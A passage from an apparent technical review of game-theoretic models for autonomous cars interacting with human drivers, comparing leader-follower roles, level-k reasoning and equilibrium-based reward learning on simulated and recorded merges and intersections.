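|---|---|---|---|---|---|
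| Follower | Leader | 0.5 | 0.875 | −0.688 | −0.234 |
| Leader | Follower | 0.625 | 0.75 | −0.609 | −0.297 |
| Leader | Leader | 0.625 | 0.875 | −0.688 | −0.289 |
| Follower | Follower | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.625 | −0.250 |

This model can describe two leaders or two followers because neither agent's choice depends on the other's actual role. In a strict Stackelberg game, two followers would each need to see the other's action before choosing their own.

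When the robot leads and the human follows, both do slightly better than in the strict game, where the rewards were −0.25 for the robot and −0.75 for the human. In the strict game, the leader speeds up to make the follower slow down. A cautious follower has already slowed down, so the leader has no reason to speed up.

The change also affects the weight a robot would learn. In the previous section, the follower formula, w = 2(1 − h)/r, gave the wrong weight for a leading human. Here it gives the correct weight for a leader, 2(1 − 0.625)/0.75 = 1, because this leader treats the robot's caution as fixed within that decision. For a follower it gives 1.14, because the follower prepared for a robot at speed 1 but met one at 0.875. Learning the correct weight therefore depends on how the robot's model defines leading, as well as on who is leading.

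Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are partly conventional. If the cautious driver were the "leader" and the other driver responded to them, the equations would be the same with the names swapped. They call the more assertive driver the leader because that fits the rules of the road.

They also assign the roles by those rules, without inferring anything from behaviour. Before both cars have entered an intersection, the one closer to it leads. If the distances are too similar to tell apart, a car coming from the right leads, and if that doesn't settle it, a car going straight leads one that is turning. If no rule applies, each car takes the follower role.

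A rule that each car yields to the car on its right causes deadlock when four cars arrive at a crossroads together. Li and colleagues let the stopped cars edge forward at random until one is clearly ahead and becomes the leader. In a simulation with eight cars, one moved forward in this way and the others followed in clockwise order.

With more than two cars, a driver can have a different role with each of the other drivers. Li and colleagues simulated an intersection where a red car had to yield to a green car but had right of way over a blue one. The blue car used a different model, which ignored right of way and estimated how other drivers reason. When the red car yielded to the green car, the blue car classed it as conservative and went ahead of it. A robot that infers a single role for each driver could make the same mistake.

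Treating cars in pairs also keeps the computation manageable. Ten cars form 45 pairs but have more than 3.6 million possible orders of leadership. In Li and colleagues' model, each car scores an action separately against every other car and keeps the lowest score. Khan and Fridovich-Keil's filter handles only two agents, and they list the rapid growth in possible hierarchies as a problem for larger groups.

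### Persuading a driver to change role

Later versions of this model infer the role. Liu (2023), in *Model-free Learning and Interaction-aware Control for Safe Autonomous Driving*, estimates other drivers' intentions while a robot merges onto a highway before its lane ends. Liu reports a high success rate in simulations and on recorded traffic, though the recorded traffic is a limited test because those drivers cannot make room for the robot.

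He and colleagues also have the robot try to change the other driver's role. The robot updates its belief about that role by comparing the driver's movements with what a leader and a follower would do. When it considers a plan, it also predicts what the driver would conclude about the robot's role from the first part of the plan. If the driver decides that the robot is leading, the driver may switch to following, and the robot accounts for this when planning the rest of its trajectory.

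The researchers simulated two cars approaching an intersection, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The robot was not given the driver's actual chance of switching roles, so they varied both that chance and the value the robot assumed.

| Driver's starting role | Actual chance of switching | Chance assumed by the robot | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Leader | 30% | 100% | 78.1% |
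| Leader | 100% | 98% | 78.9% |
| Leader | 100% | 95% | 0.0% |
| Follower | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Follower | 100% | 95% | 38.9% |
| Follower | 100% | 70% | 1.2% |

In these simulations, a robot that used the basic leader-follower model without trying to persuade anyone never arrived before a driver who started as leader, so persuasion made a large difference. None of the runs had a collision.

But the robot persuades people only when it is almost certain that they will give in. He et al. link the sudden drop in persuasion between 98% and 95% certainty to the planner's safety limit, which allows at most a 2% chance of getting too close to the other car. If the robot estimates that one driver in 20 will refuse to switch, an assertive plan no longer meets the limit, so the robot gives way even to most drivers who were following from the start.

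Real drivers are unlikely to be that predictable. The people in Sagheb and colleagues' study yielded less as they got used to the robot, so an accurate estimate of their willingness to switch would probably have been well below 98%. A robot using that estimate would lose most of its advantage here, and one that assumed 100% would be relying on a false belief. The simulated drivers also changed roles by the same kind of rule the robot used to predict them, which real drivers may not do.

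### When the role changes during an encounter

A robot that assumes the role is constant can be slow to notice a change. Suppose the robot in the merging game considers only β = 50 and drives at r = 1. It sees a driver follow ten times at 0.5 and then start leading at 0.667. The first ten observations make following more than 100,000 times as probable as leading. The robot needs ten observations of leading before leading becomes the more probable role.

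If the robot instead allows a 2% chance of switching before each observation, as Khan and Fridovich-Keil do, it needs only three. But it can then never be completely sure. Even after a long series of observations at 0.5, it still assigns leading a probability of about 1%.

Tian and colleagues' method makes no such allowance, but its confidence estimate offers some protection. If a driver's new behaviour is very unlikely under the old role, the robot's confidence in both roles may fall and make it drive cautiously, which is safer than acting on the wrong one.

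In the model by He and colleagues, simulated drivers can change roles, but each driver assumes that the other's role is constant. The robot also starts every new plan by assuming that the human has no idea whether the robot is leading, even if it has spent several seconds making that clear.

Some researchers still fix the role before the encounter, as Kataria and colleagues did with the yes-or-no setting in their small physical cars. In one test, the other car approached quickly and then braked. A car set to lead went ahead once the way was clear, but a car set to follow stayed stopped. A car that used a Nash equilibrium also stayed stopped, so the follower role was not the only possible cause.

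Computing time does not seem to be the obstacle in such a simple game. Solving it took at most 0.76 milliseconds on the car's own computer, which had 10 milliseconds for each decision, so there should easily be time to solve a second game with the roles reversed. But the cars only chose between a few constant accelerations, and in Khan and Fridovich-Keil's timings, computing time grows quickly in richer games.

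### Separating the role from the reward

These methods infer the role but assume the reward. Khan and Fridovich-Keil take both agents' objectives as known, and He and colleagues write the rewards themselves. Tian and colleagues learn the reward weights from traffic data beforehand and hold them fixed while they infer the role.

If the assumed weights are wrong, the inferred role can be wrong. Suppose the robot drives at r = 1 and assumes w = 1, so it predicts a speed of 0.5 for a follower and 0.667 for a leader. A follower whose true weight is 2/3 also drives at 0.667, so the robot infers that this person is leading. This is the reverse of the error in the previous section, where a wrong role led to a wrong weight. The confidence estimate does not reveal the error, because the driver's speed fits the leader model perfectly.

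Learning the weights beforehand from ordinary driving does not avoid the problem, because that fit also had to assume something about who was leading. Any error in that assumption carries over into the weights. Tian and colleagues took their weights from the same traffic dataset they later used to test the monitor, so the test was unlikely to reveal such an error.

None of these methods estimates the role and the reward together. Khan and Fridovich-Keil say that techniques for inferring objectives already exist, but that researchers may still need to establish whether a computer can infer objectives and leadership at the same time. The behaviour also has to contain enough information to distinguish the role from the reward.

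A robot could get that information by changing its own speed. In the merging game with v = 0.5, three kinds of driver would react as follows:

| Driver | Speed when r = 1 | Speed when r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower, w = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Follower, w = 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.867 |
| Leader, w = 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The less careful follower and the leader are indistinguishable at r = 1. When the robot slows to 0.4, the follower speeds up, while the leader keeps the speed they had already chosen. The robot can therefore infer the role from whether the person speeds up, and then work out the weight. With noise of about 0.1 in people's speeds, it would need a few repetitions.

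This test has to be brief because it could change the person's role while the robot is trying to measure it. A leader expects the robot to respond in a certain way, and if it doesn't, they may reconsider and start to follow.

Varying the robot's speed does not show whether a person driving at v = 1 is a leader or a follower. Leaders drive at that speed with almost any weights, as does a follower who does not care about danger, and neither reacts when the robot changes speed. To distinguish them, the robot would have to yield less readily and make sure people know this.

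Comparison questions can also help separate a person's weights from their role, because the answers depend much less on whether the person would lead or follow on the road. A car could learn its owner's weights from such questions and then infer the owner's role from their driving. For strangers, it could start with a range of weights from a survey of many drivers. It would have to keep that range in its belief, because using a single average weight would repeat the mistake with the less careful follower.

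Some leader-follower models make it harder to separate a person's role from their reward because they assign different rewards to different roles. In Li and colleagues' model, a follower wants to keep at least as much space around the car as a leader does, and usually more. A driver who hangs back could be following or could value space, and the model treats both as part of the same role. That may be good enough for simulating traffic, but it prevents a robot from learning one reward that holds in both roles.

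Roles can also be a matter of degree, especially in physical collaboration. Two people carrying a table may each steer a little and give way a little. In the merging game, let λ be the share of the robot's response that the human counts on, from 0 for a follower to 1 for a leader:

2(1 − h) = w·(r − λ·v·h/2)

When w = 1, v = 0.5 and the robot responds as well as it can, the human drives at 0.571 for λ = 0, 0.615 for λ = 0.5 and 0.667 for λ = 1. Allowing intermediate values of λ is more realistic than choosing between two roles, but more explanations then fit the same behaviour. If the human drives at 0.667 and the robot at 0.833, w could be anything from 0.8 to 1, depending on λ. A robot that sees people in only one kind of encounter cannot narrow this range by collecting more observations.

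## Replacing roles with depth of reasoning: method and test on merging traffic

A leading driver reasons one step further than a following driver, by working out how the other car will respond. In their paper on learning rewards in multi-agent games, Tian and colleagues replace the two roles with the number of steps each driver reasons. Unlike the methods in the previous section, theirs infers this number for each driver and learns both drivers' reward weights at the same time.

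### From level 0 upwards

Tian and colleagues use the quantal level-k model, in which every agent has a level of reasoning. "Quantal" means that the agents are noisily optimal. Level-0 agents do not think about other agents' decisions. In the experiments, they pursue the best immediate reward and treat everyone else as a stationary object. Agents at higher levels assume that everyone else reasons exactly one level below them, so a level-1 agent responds as if all the others were at level 0, and a level-2 agent as if they were at level 1.

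In the merging game with w = 1 and v = 0.5, a level-0 human treats the robot as parked. The danger term disappears, so the human drives at 1, and a level-0 robot does the same. After that, each speed is the best response to the other car's speed one row up:

| Level | Human's speed | Robot's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.844 |
| 4 | 0.578 | 0.859 |
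| Nash equilibrium | 0.571 | 0.857 |

Level 1 resembles a follower and level 2 resembles a leader. Their speeds match those of the cautious followers and their leaders in the previous section, because a follower who prepares for the worst also expects the other car to drive at 1. By level 4, both speeds are within 0.01 of the Nash equilibrium.

The numbering of the levels depends on what level-0 drivers do. If they prepared for the worst, the human would start at 0.5 and the robot at 0.75, and a human who drove at 0.625 would count as level 1 instead of level 2. Tian and colleagues therefore still have to fix the behaviour of level 0 in advance, even though they no longer fix roles.

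On the road, an agent at each level has a policy, which gives the probability of every action in every situation. To compute the level-k policy, the algorithm first finds the value Q of each action. This is the total reward the agent can expect if everyone else follows their level-(k − 1) policies. The probability of an action is then:

P_k(action | situation) ∝ exp(λ × Q_k(situation, action))

Here λ has the same function as β in earlier sections. Because a policy covers every situation, a level-1 driver can still brake when the other car does something unexpected. But the level-1 driver still believes the other driver is at level 0, whatever the other driver does.

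### Learning levels and rewards together

Nobody can observe a driver's level directly, so the algorithm keeps a belief about it. It starts with the same probability for every level and updates the belief after each recorded action:

b_new(k) ∝ b_old(k) × P_k(action | situation, weights)

Suppose a human in the merging game is at level 1 or 2, with w = 1 and β = 50. If the human drives at 0.625, the probability that the human is at level 2 rises from 50% to 69%.

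This calculation needs the weights, which are still unknown, so the algorithm starts with a guess and uses it to compute every level's policy for both drivers. It then uses the recorded encounters to calculate how probable each level is for each driver. Next, it changes the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, giving each level influence in proportion to its current probability. It repeats these steps with the new weights until the weights settle.

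The quantity it maximises is:

Σ P(levels | encounter, weights) × log P(encounter | levels, weights)

The sum runs over all encounters and all combinations of levels. Tian and colleagues describe it as an approximation to the ordinary log-likelihood. With equal starting probabilities, it equals the log-likelihood plus a constant, minus the entropy of the belief about levels. If two sets of weights explain the recordings equally well, the algorithm therefore selects the set that leaves less uncertainty about the drivers' levels, which may make its estimates of those levels overconfident.

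The algorithm has to learn both drivers' rewards together because each driver's policy depends on what the other driver wants. A level-1 driver predicts a level-0 driver, who is also pursuing a reward, so the model assumes that drivers know each other's reward weights. It also assumes that drivers expect others to make mistakes as often as they do themselves.

Modeling depth of reasoning still leaves ambiguity between how people think and what they want. A human who drives at 0.625 could be a level-2 driver with w = 1 or a level-1 driver with w = 0.75. Distinguishing the two requires encounters in which they would behave differently, and the algorithm assumes that each driver position has one set of weights across all encounters.

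The method also requires a lot of computation. For the driving task, Tian and colleagues divide positions and speeds into a grid of 250,000 situations, and the algorithm must compute the value of every action in each one, for every level and both drivers. They list being limited to such grids as a weakness of the method and suggest replacing the table of values with a neural network.

### Tests on simulated agents

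Tian and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a simulated merge and on the arcade game Pac-Man, where a ghost chases a player collecting dots. For each task they chose the reward weights by hand and generated 30 encounters between agents with various levels of reasoning, starting from random positions. The learned weights correlated strongly with the true ones, and the probability of the recorded behaviour under the learned weights approached its probability under the true model.

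These tests favour the method because the simulated agents reasoned exactly as the algorithm assumed. Tian and colleagues call the comparison with rival methods here mainly a sanity check. The tests do show that the algorithm can recover rewards without being given anyone's level, provided the model of reasoning is right. Even with the right model, the ambiguity between levels and weights could have prevented this.

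### Forty-five merges at one on-ramp

The more interesting test uses forced merges from the INTERACTION dataset, which contains traffic recorded in several countries. Tian and colleagues used 30 merges at a site in China for training and another 15 for testing. In each, a car in the lower lane has to move into the upper lane, where another car is already driving.

They compared their method with two others. One is based on probabilistic recursive reasoning and assumes every driver reasons at level 1. The other fixes leader-follower roles and fits each driver's reward, taking the other driver's recorded trajectory as given. All three used the same progress, comfort and safety features. They then tested how well each method could reproduce the test merges from its learned rewards.

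| Method | Average distance from the real trajectories | Correct decisions about yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred | 10.86 | 0.93 |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.38 | 0.73 |
| Fixed leader-follower roles | 24.02 | 0.60 |

The paper gives no unit for the distances. If they are in metres, even the best method's predictions were off by more than two car lengths on average, so it was much better at predicting who would yield than where the cars would be.

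The decision scores correspond to 14 correct merges out of 15 for the new method, 11 for the level-1 method and 9 for the fixed-role method, which was barely better than tossing a coin. But 15 merges are too few to be sure of the ranking. Even if the new method was right every time the fixed-role method was, they would differ on only five merges, and if the two were equally good, all five would favor the same method about 6% of the time. Likewise, the figure for the three-merge lead over the level-1 method is 25%.

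Tian and colleagues describe one test merge in detail, chosen because it was complicated. Both drivers sped up at first. The merging driver then slowed slightly, saw the other driver slow down too, and accelerated into the gap. The new method reproduced this sequence. With everyone at level 1, both simulated drivers held back until the end of the lane forced the merging car to go, as one would expect if each assumed the other would carry on regardless. With fixed roles, the merging car wrongly yielded.

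The methods also learned different weights when Tian and colleagues ran each one 15 times from random starting weights. With their own method, the merging driver's weights balanced safety, progress and comfort, while the upper-lane driver's weights were mostly on progress and comfort. The level-1 method gave both drivers weights that leaned towards safety and comfort. With fixed roles, the merging driver's weights leaned the same way, but the upper-lane driver's weights fell into two clusters across the runs, one mainly on safety and the other mainly on progress.

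Tian and colleagues attribute the clusters to the fixed roles. This is plausible, because a method that assumes everyone follows would infer that an upper-lane driver who expects the other car to wait is careless, and that one who gives way is careful. If the recordings contain both kinds of driver, a method with one set of weights cannot fit them all well. But all 15 runs used the same recordings, so the immediate cause of the clusters is that the search stopped in different places, which can happen even when the model is right. Comparing how well the two clusters fit, or checking whether they matched different groups of drivers, would have helped to show whether the fixed roles were responsible.

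The new method's weights may also be wrong. Tian and colleagues find them intuitive because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to drivers without it. But that habit reflects what drivers expect from each other, which the levels were supposed to capture. A driver who leaves safety to someone else may care as much as anyone about avoiding a crash. If the method separated expectations from values perfectly, the habit would affect the inferred levels but not the safety weight. The true rewards of real drivers are unknown, so the test cannot show whether the low safety weight reflects what these drivers value or an error in the model.

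### Why roles cannot explain the whole gap

Besides assigning fixed roles, the fixed-role method treats the other driver's whole trajectory as known in advance, so its drivers never react to a surprise. It also learns each driver's reward separately. Any of these differences from the new method could have made it perform worse.

When the method reproduces a merge, each simulated driver responds to the other driver's known trajectory, not to what the other simulated driver is doing. Each therefore accommodates the other, and their two trajectories may not fit together. Tian and colleagues call this a leader-follower method, but neither simulated driver leads. A fairer test of fixed roles would have had one simulated driver lead and the other follow, with both able to react.

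Comparing the two rival methods gives a rough idea of how much these other differences matter. The level-1 method also fixes in advance how everyone reasons, but it learns both rewards together and lets drivers react to each other. Its average error is 6.64 lower than the fixed-role method's, about half of the new method's 13.16 advantage over fixed roles. That half cannot come from inferring how people reason.

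The other half, between the level-1 method and the new one, is better evidence for letting the depth of reasoning vary between drivers. This comparison also has a weakness, because the paper does not explain how the new method chose levels for the test merges. If it inferred them from the test trajectories, it had some information about who would yield that the level-1 method did not have.

Tian and colleagues assume that a driver's level stays constant during an encounter, but they noticed in the traffic data that drivers sometimes seem to compete at the beginning to dominate the interaction. This matters because drivers often settle who goes first in the early seconds of a merge. The switching probability that Khan and Fridovich-Keil use for roles could also be applied to levels, but this would add uncertainty about each driver.

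*Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on how stable these patterns are. Li and colleagues measured when each driver's speed first departed from what the road alone would explain, in six traffic datasets. In 59% of the merges from the INTERACTION dataset, the two drivers' changes came within 0.4 seconds of each other, and in 37% one driver clearly changed first. When there was an order, it usually stayed the same throughout the encounter. They conclude that different games suit different interactions. But the order of the changes does not show how deeply the drivers reason, because the driver who changes speed first may be anticipating a reaction or may not have noticed the other car. Li and colleagues also found that an early change was not always followed by a measurable response.

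### Learning from equilibrium play

A robot can also avoid assigning roles by assuming that people are at an equilibrium. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) defines the problem as finding rewards for which the observed behaviour is a Nash equilibrium.

*Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) does this for whole trajectories that the robot sees only imperfectly. At an equilibrium, the slope of each driver's reward is zero. Peters and colleagues write this condition as a set of equations, then look for weights and trajectories that satisfy the equations exactly while staying as close as possible to the measurements.

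The equations can help the robot estimate what its sensors missed, such as how hard a car is braking, because the braking has to make sense for that driver. The same equations extend beyond the last measurement, so the method learns the drivers' objectives and predicts their next moves at the same time. It must rule out all-zero weights, for example by requiring the weights to add up to one. In simulated traffic, Peters and colleagues recovered preferences about speed and collision avoidance that closely matched the true ones.

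They use open-loop equilibria, which they suggest suit situations where people cannot see what is coming or do not think about what they might learn later. If the robot can measure everything perfectly, the equations separate, and it can estimate each driver's weights by taking the other driver's trajectory as given. The fixed-role method does the same, but also allows for mistakes. The poor result for fixed roles in the test by Tian and colleagues therefore also counts to some extent against open-loop equilibria.

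*Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021) avoids both the open-loop assumption and the assumption that people never make mistakes. Its drivers respond to the current situation at every step and are noisily optimal, much as in the level-k model. But each driver averages over the policies that the others actually follow, whereas a level-k driver averages over the policies of people one level down. As the noise shrinks, the result approaches an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

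To learn the weights, Mehr and colleagues start with a guess, compute the noisy equilibrium and simulate encounters from it. They then adjust one driver's weights by comparing simulated and recorded feature totals, as Ziebart and colleagues did for taxi drivers. But changing one driver's weights changes how everyone behaves, so the algorithm has to solve the game again before adjusting the next driver's weights.

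They tested the method on 87 merges at a single on-ramp in China, also from INTERACTION. They compared it with the Levine and Koltun method that Sadigh used, which they applied to each driver separately, treating the other cars as obstacles. The equilibrium method predicted positions over five seconds significantly better. It was about as accurate as the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers follow the car in front, which the researchers had tuned to the same data.

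The equilibrium model matched the merging cars' average speed better than the obstacle method did, but it was worse at matching the gap between the merging car and the car behind it, the two cars whose interaction it was meant to explain. The real merging cars averaged 3.27 metres per second, against 3.37 in the equilibrium simulations and 2.95 with the obstacle method. The average gap was 7.45 metres in reality, 8.72 in the equilibrium simulations and 7.01 with the obstacle method. Mehr and colleagues think distances are subject to more uncertainty than speeds. They seem to have measured the errors on the same merges they used for learning, so the results give little evidence of how well the model would predict new encounters.

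### Do people play equilibria?

Tian and colleagues object that equilibrium methods assume people can reason without limit and know that everyone else can too. They cite laboratory evidence that people rarely behave this way. Mehr and colleagues share the concern. Their noisy equilibrium is one way to address it, because it assumes only that people are more likely to choose better actions, not that they always find the best one.

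That reply accounts for random mistakes but not systematic ones. Tian and colleagues stress that people depart from equilibrium in consistent directions. At a noisy equilibrium, drivers make errors in their own choices but predict other drivers' choices correctly on average, whereas a level-k driver can mispredict them every time.

The merging game shows how such mistakes affect learning. Suppose the human's true weight is 1 and a learner assumes equilibrium, so it computes w = 2(1 − h)/r:

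| Human's level | Robot's level | h | r | Inferred w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.86 |

Level-1 drivers slow down because they expect a faster car than the one they meet, so they look more careful than they are. The estimate is right only in the third row, where the human has correctly guessed how the robot reasons.

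A Nash equilibrium can describe a mixed population of drivers well even if none of them reasons that way. If half the drivers are at level 1 and half at level 2, their average speed is 0.563, close to the Nash speed of 0.571, and the variation between them looks like slightly more noise. That could be accurate enough for a traffic simulator, but a robot that has to predict a particular driver would lose useful information.

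Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) give a second, similar reply in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*. They use the Nash equilibrium to compute how a conflict turns out, without claiming that drivers solve games. The model must then be judged by its predictions. But good predictions alone would not justify a robot in treating the model's weights as what people want.

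### Depth and equilibrium on recorded traffic

In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) compared the two kinds of model directly. They filmed a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, with a drone and recorded 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians. They then tested 25 models of how drivers choose manoeuvres such as turning or waiting. In some models, drivers were at level 0 or a mixture of levels 0 and 1, while in others they played a Nash equilibrium with errors.

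Nash with errors generally fitted and predicted the manoeuvres better, which counts against the claim that equilibrium is too demanding to describe drivers. But the result depended on how the modelled drivers imagined each manoeuvre. In the best versions, they considered the extremes of what another car might do while turning or waiting. When they imagined only one typical trajectory per manoeuvre, the Nash model predicted worse than all the others.

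The study is also a limited test of Tian and colleagues' approach. It stops at level 1, but drivers in the merging game start to behave like leaders only at level 2. Sarkar and Czarnecki set the weights on progress, other vehicles and pedestrians by hand. A level-k model with deeper reasoning and learned weights might have done better.

Khakpour and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because they changed only how the drivers' decisions depend on each other. They fitted a game to 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C., then predicted how vehicles left out of the fit would move, given only the starting positions and routes. In the Nash version, drivers anticipate each other. In the "independent" version, each driver responds to a prediction that the others will head for their destinations and ignore everyone. This is level-1 reasoning, though the paper does not use the term.

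| Vehicles | Error, Nash | Error, independent |
|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle to interact with | 7.62 m | 8.09 m |
| Without one | 7.16 m | 7.23 m |

The Nash version's advantage is small, about 6% for the interacting vehicles, but that is where an advantage would be expected if drivers anticipate each other. The result agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding that putting everyone at level 1 is too shallow. Khakpour and colleagues did not test a mixture of levels, so their result does not favour equilibrium over one. The versions fitted the training data almost equally well, with errors of 1.00 and 1.03 metres. Tian and colleagues report that their method made the training merges more probable than its rivals did, but the example from Washington suggests that predictions for new encounters are a better guide than fit to the training data.

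Both approaches also appear in other papers. *CHARMS* (2025) builds simulated drivers that assume everyone else is one level below them, on the grounds that people tend to overestimate their own reasoning. An earlier paper, *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020), goes further than Tian and colleagues by inferring people's attitudes to risk along with their rewards and levels. Including risk is more realistic, but it gives the learner one more possible explanation for the same cautious driving.

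*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) still fixes the roles in advance. It learns rewards from cars that cut into small gaps on German highways, and the car that cuts in is always the leader. In three of its four models, the reward for cutting in is the same whether or not the other driver yields, so the leader's prediction of the follower has no effect on its choice. The best models were right more than 75% of the time, but about 78.5% of the examples were cars that stayed in their lane, so always predicting "stay" would have scored about as well. However, up to 51% of the cut-ins the models predicted actually happened, compared with 4.4% for an earlier game-theoretic model.

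Whichever model of reasoning a learner uses, it needs recordings in which drivers come close enough to each other for concern about danger to affect their driving. Khakpour and colleagues used recordings in which crossing cars mostly stayed far apart, and they could not determine the weight on avoiding predicted conflicts for 71% of the vehicles they checked that had crossing traffic. Yet when the researchers simulated much tighter encounters, raising that weight from 100 to 1,000 cut the share that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%. They therefore recommend setting the weight from safety targets instead of learning it. That makes sense for a simulator, but a robot cannot use a weight set this way to infer how much the driver in the next lane cares about avoiding a crash.
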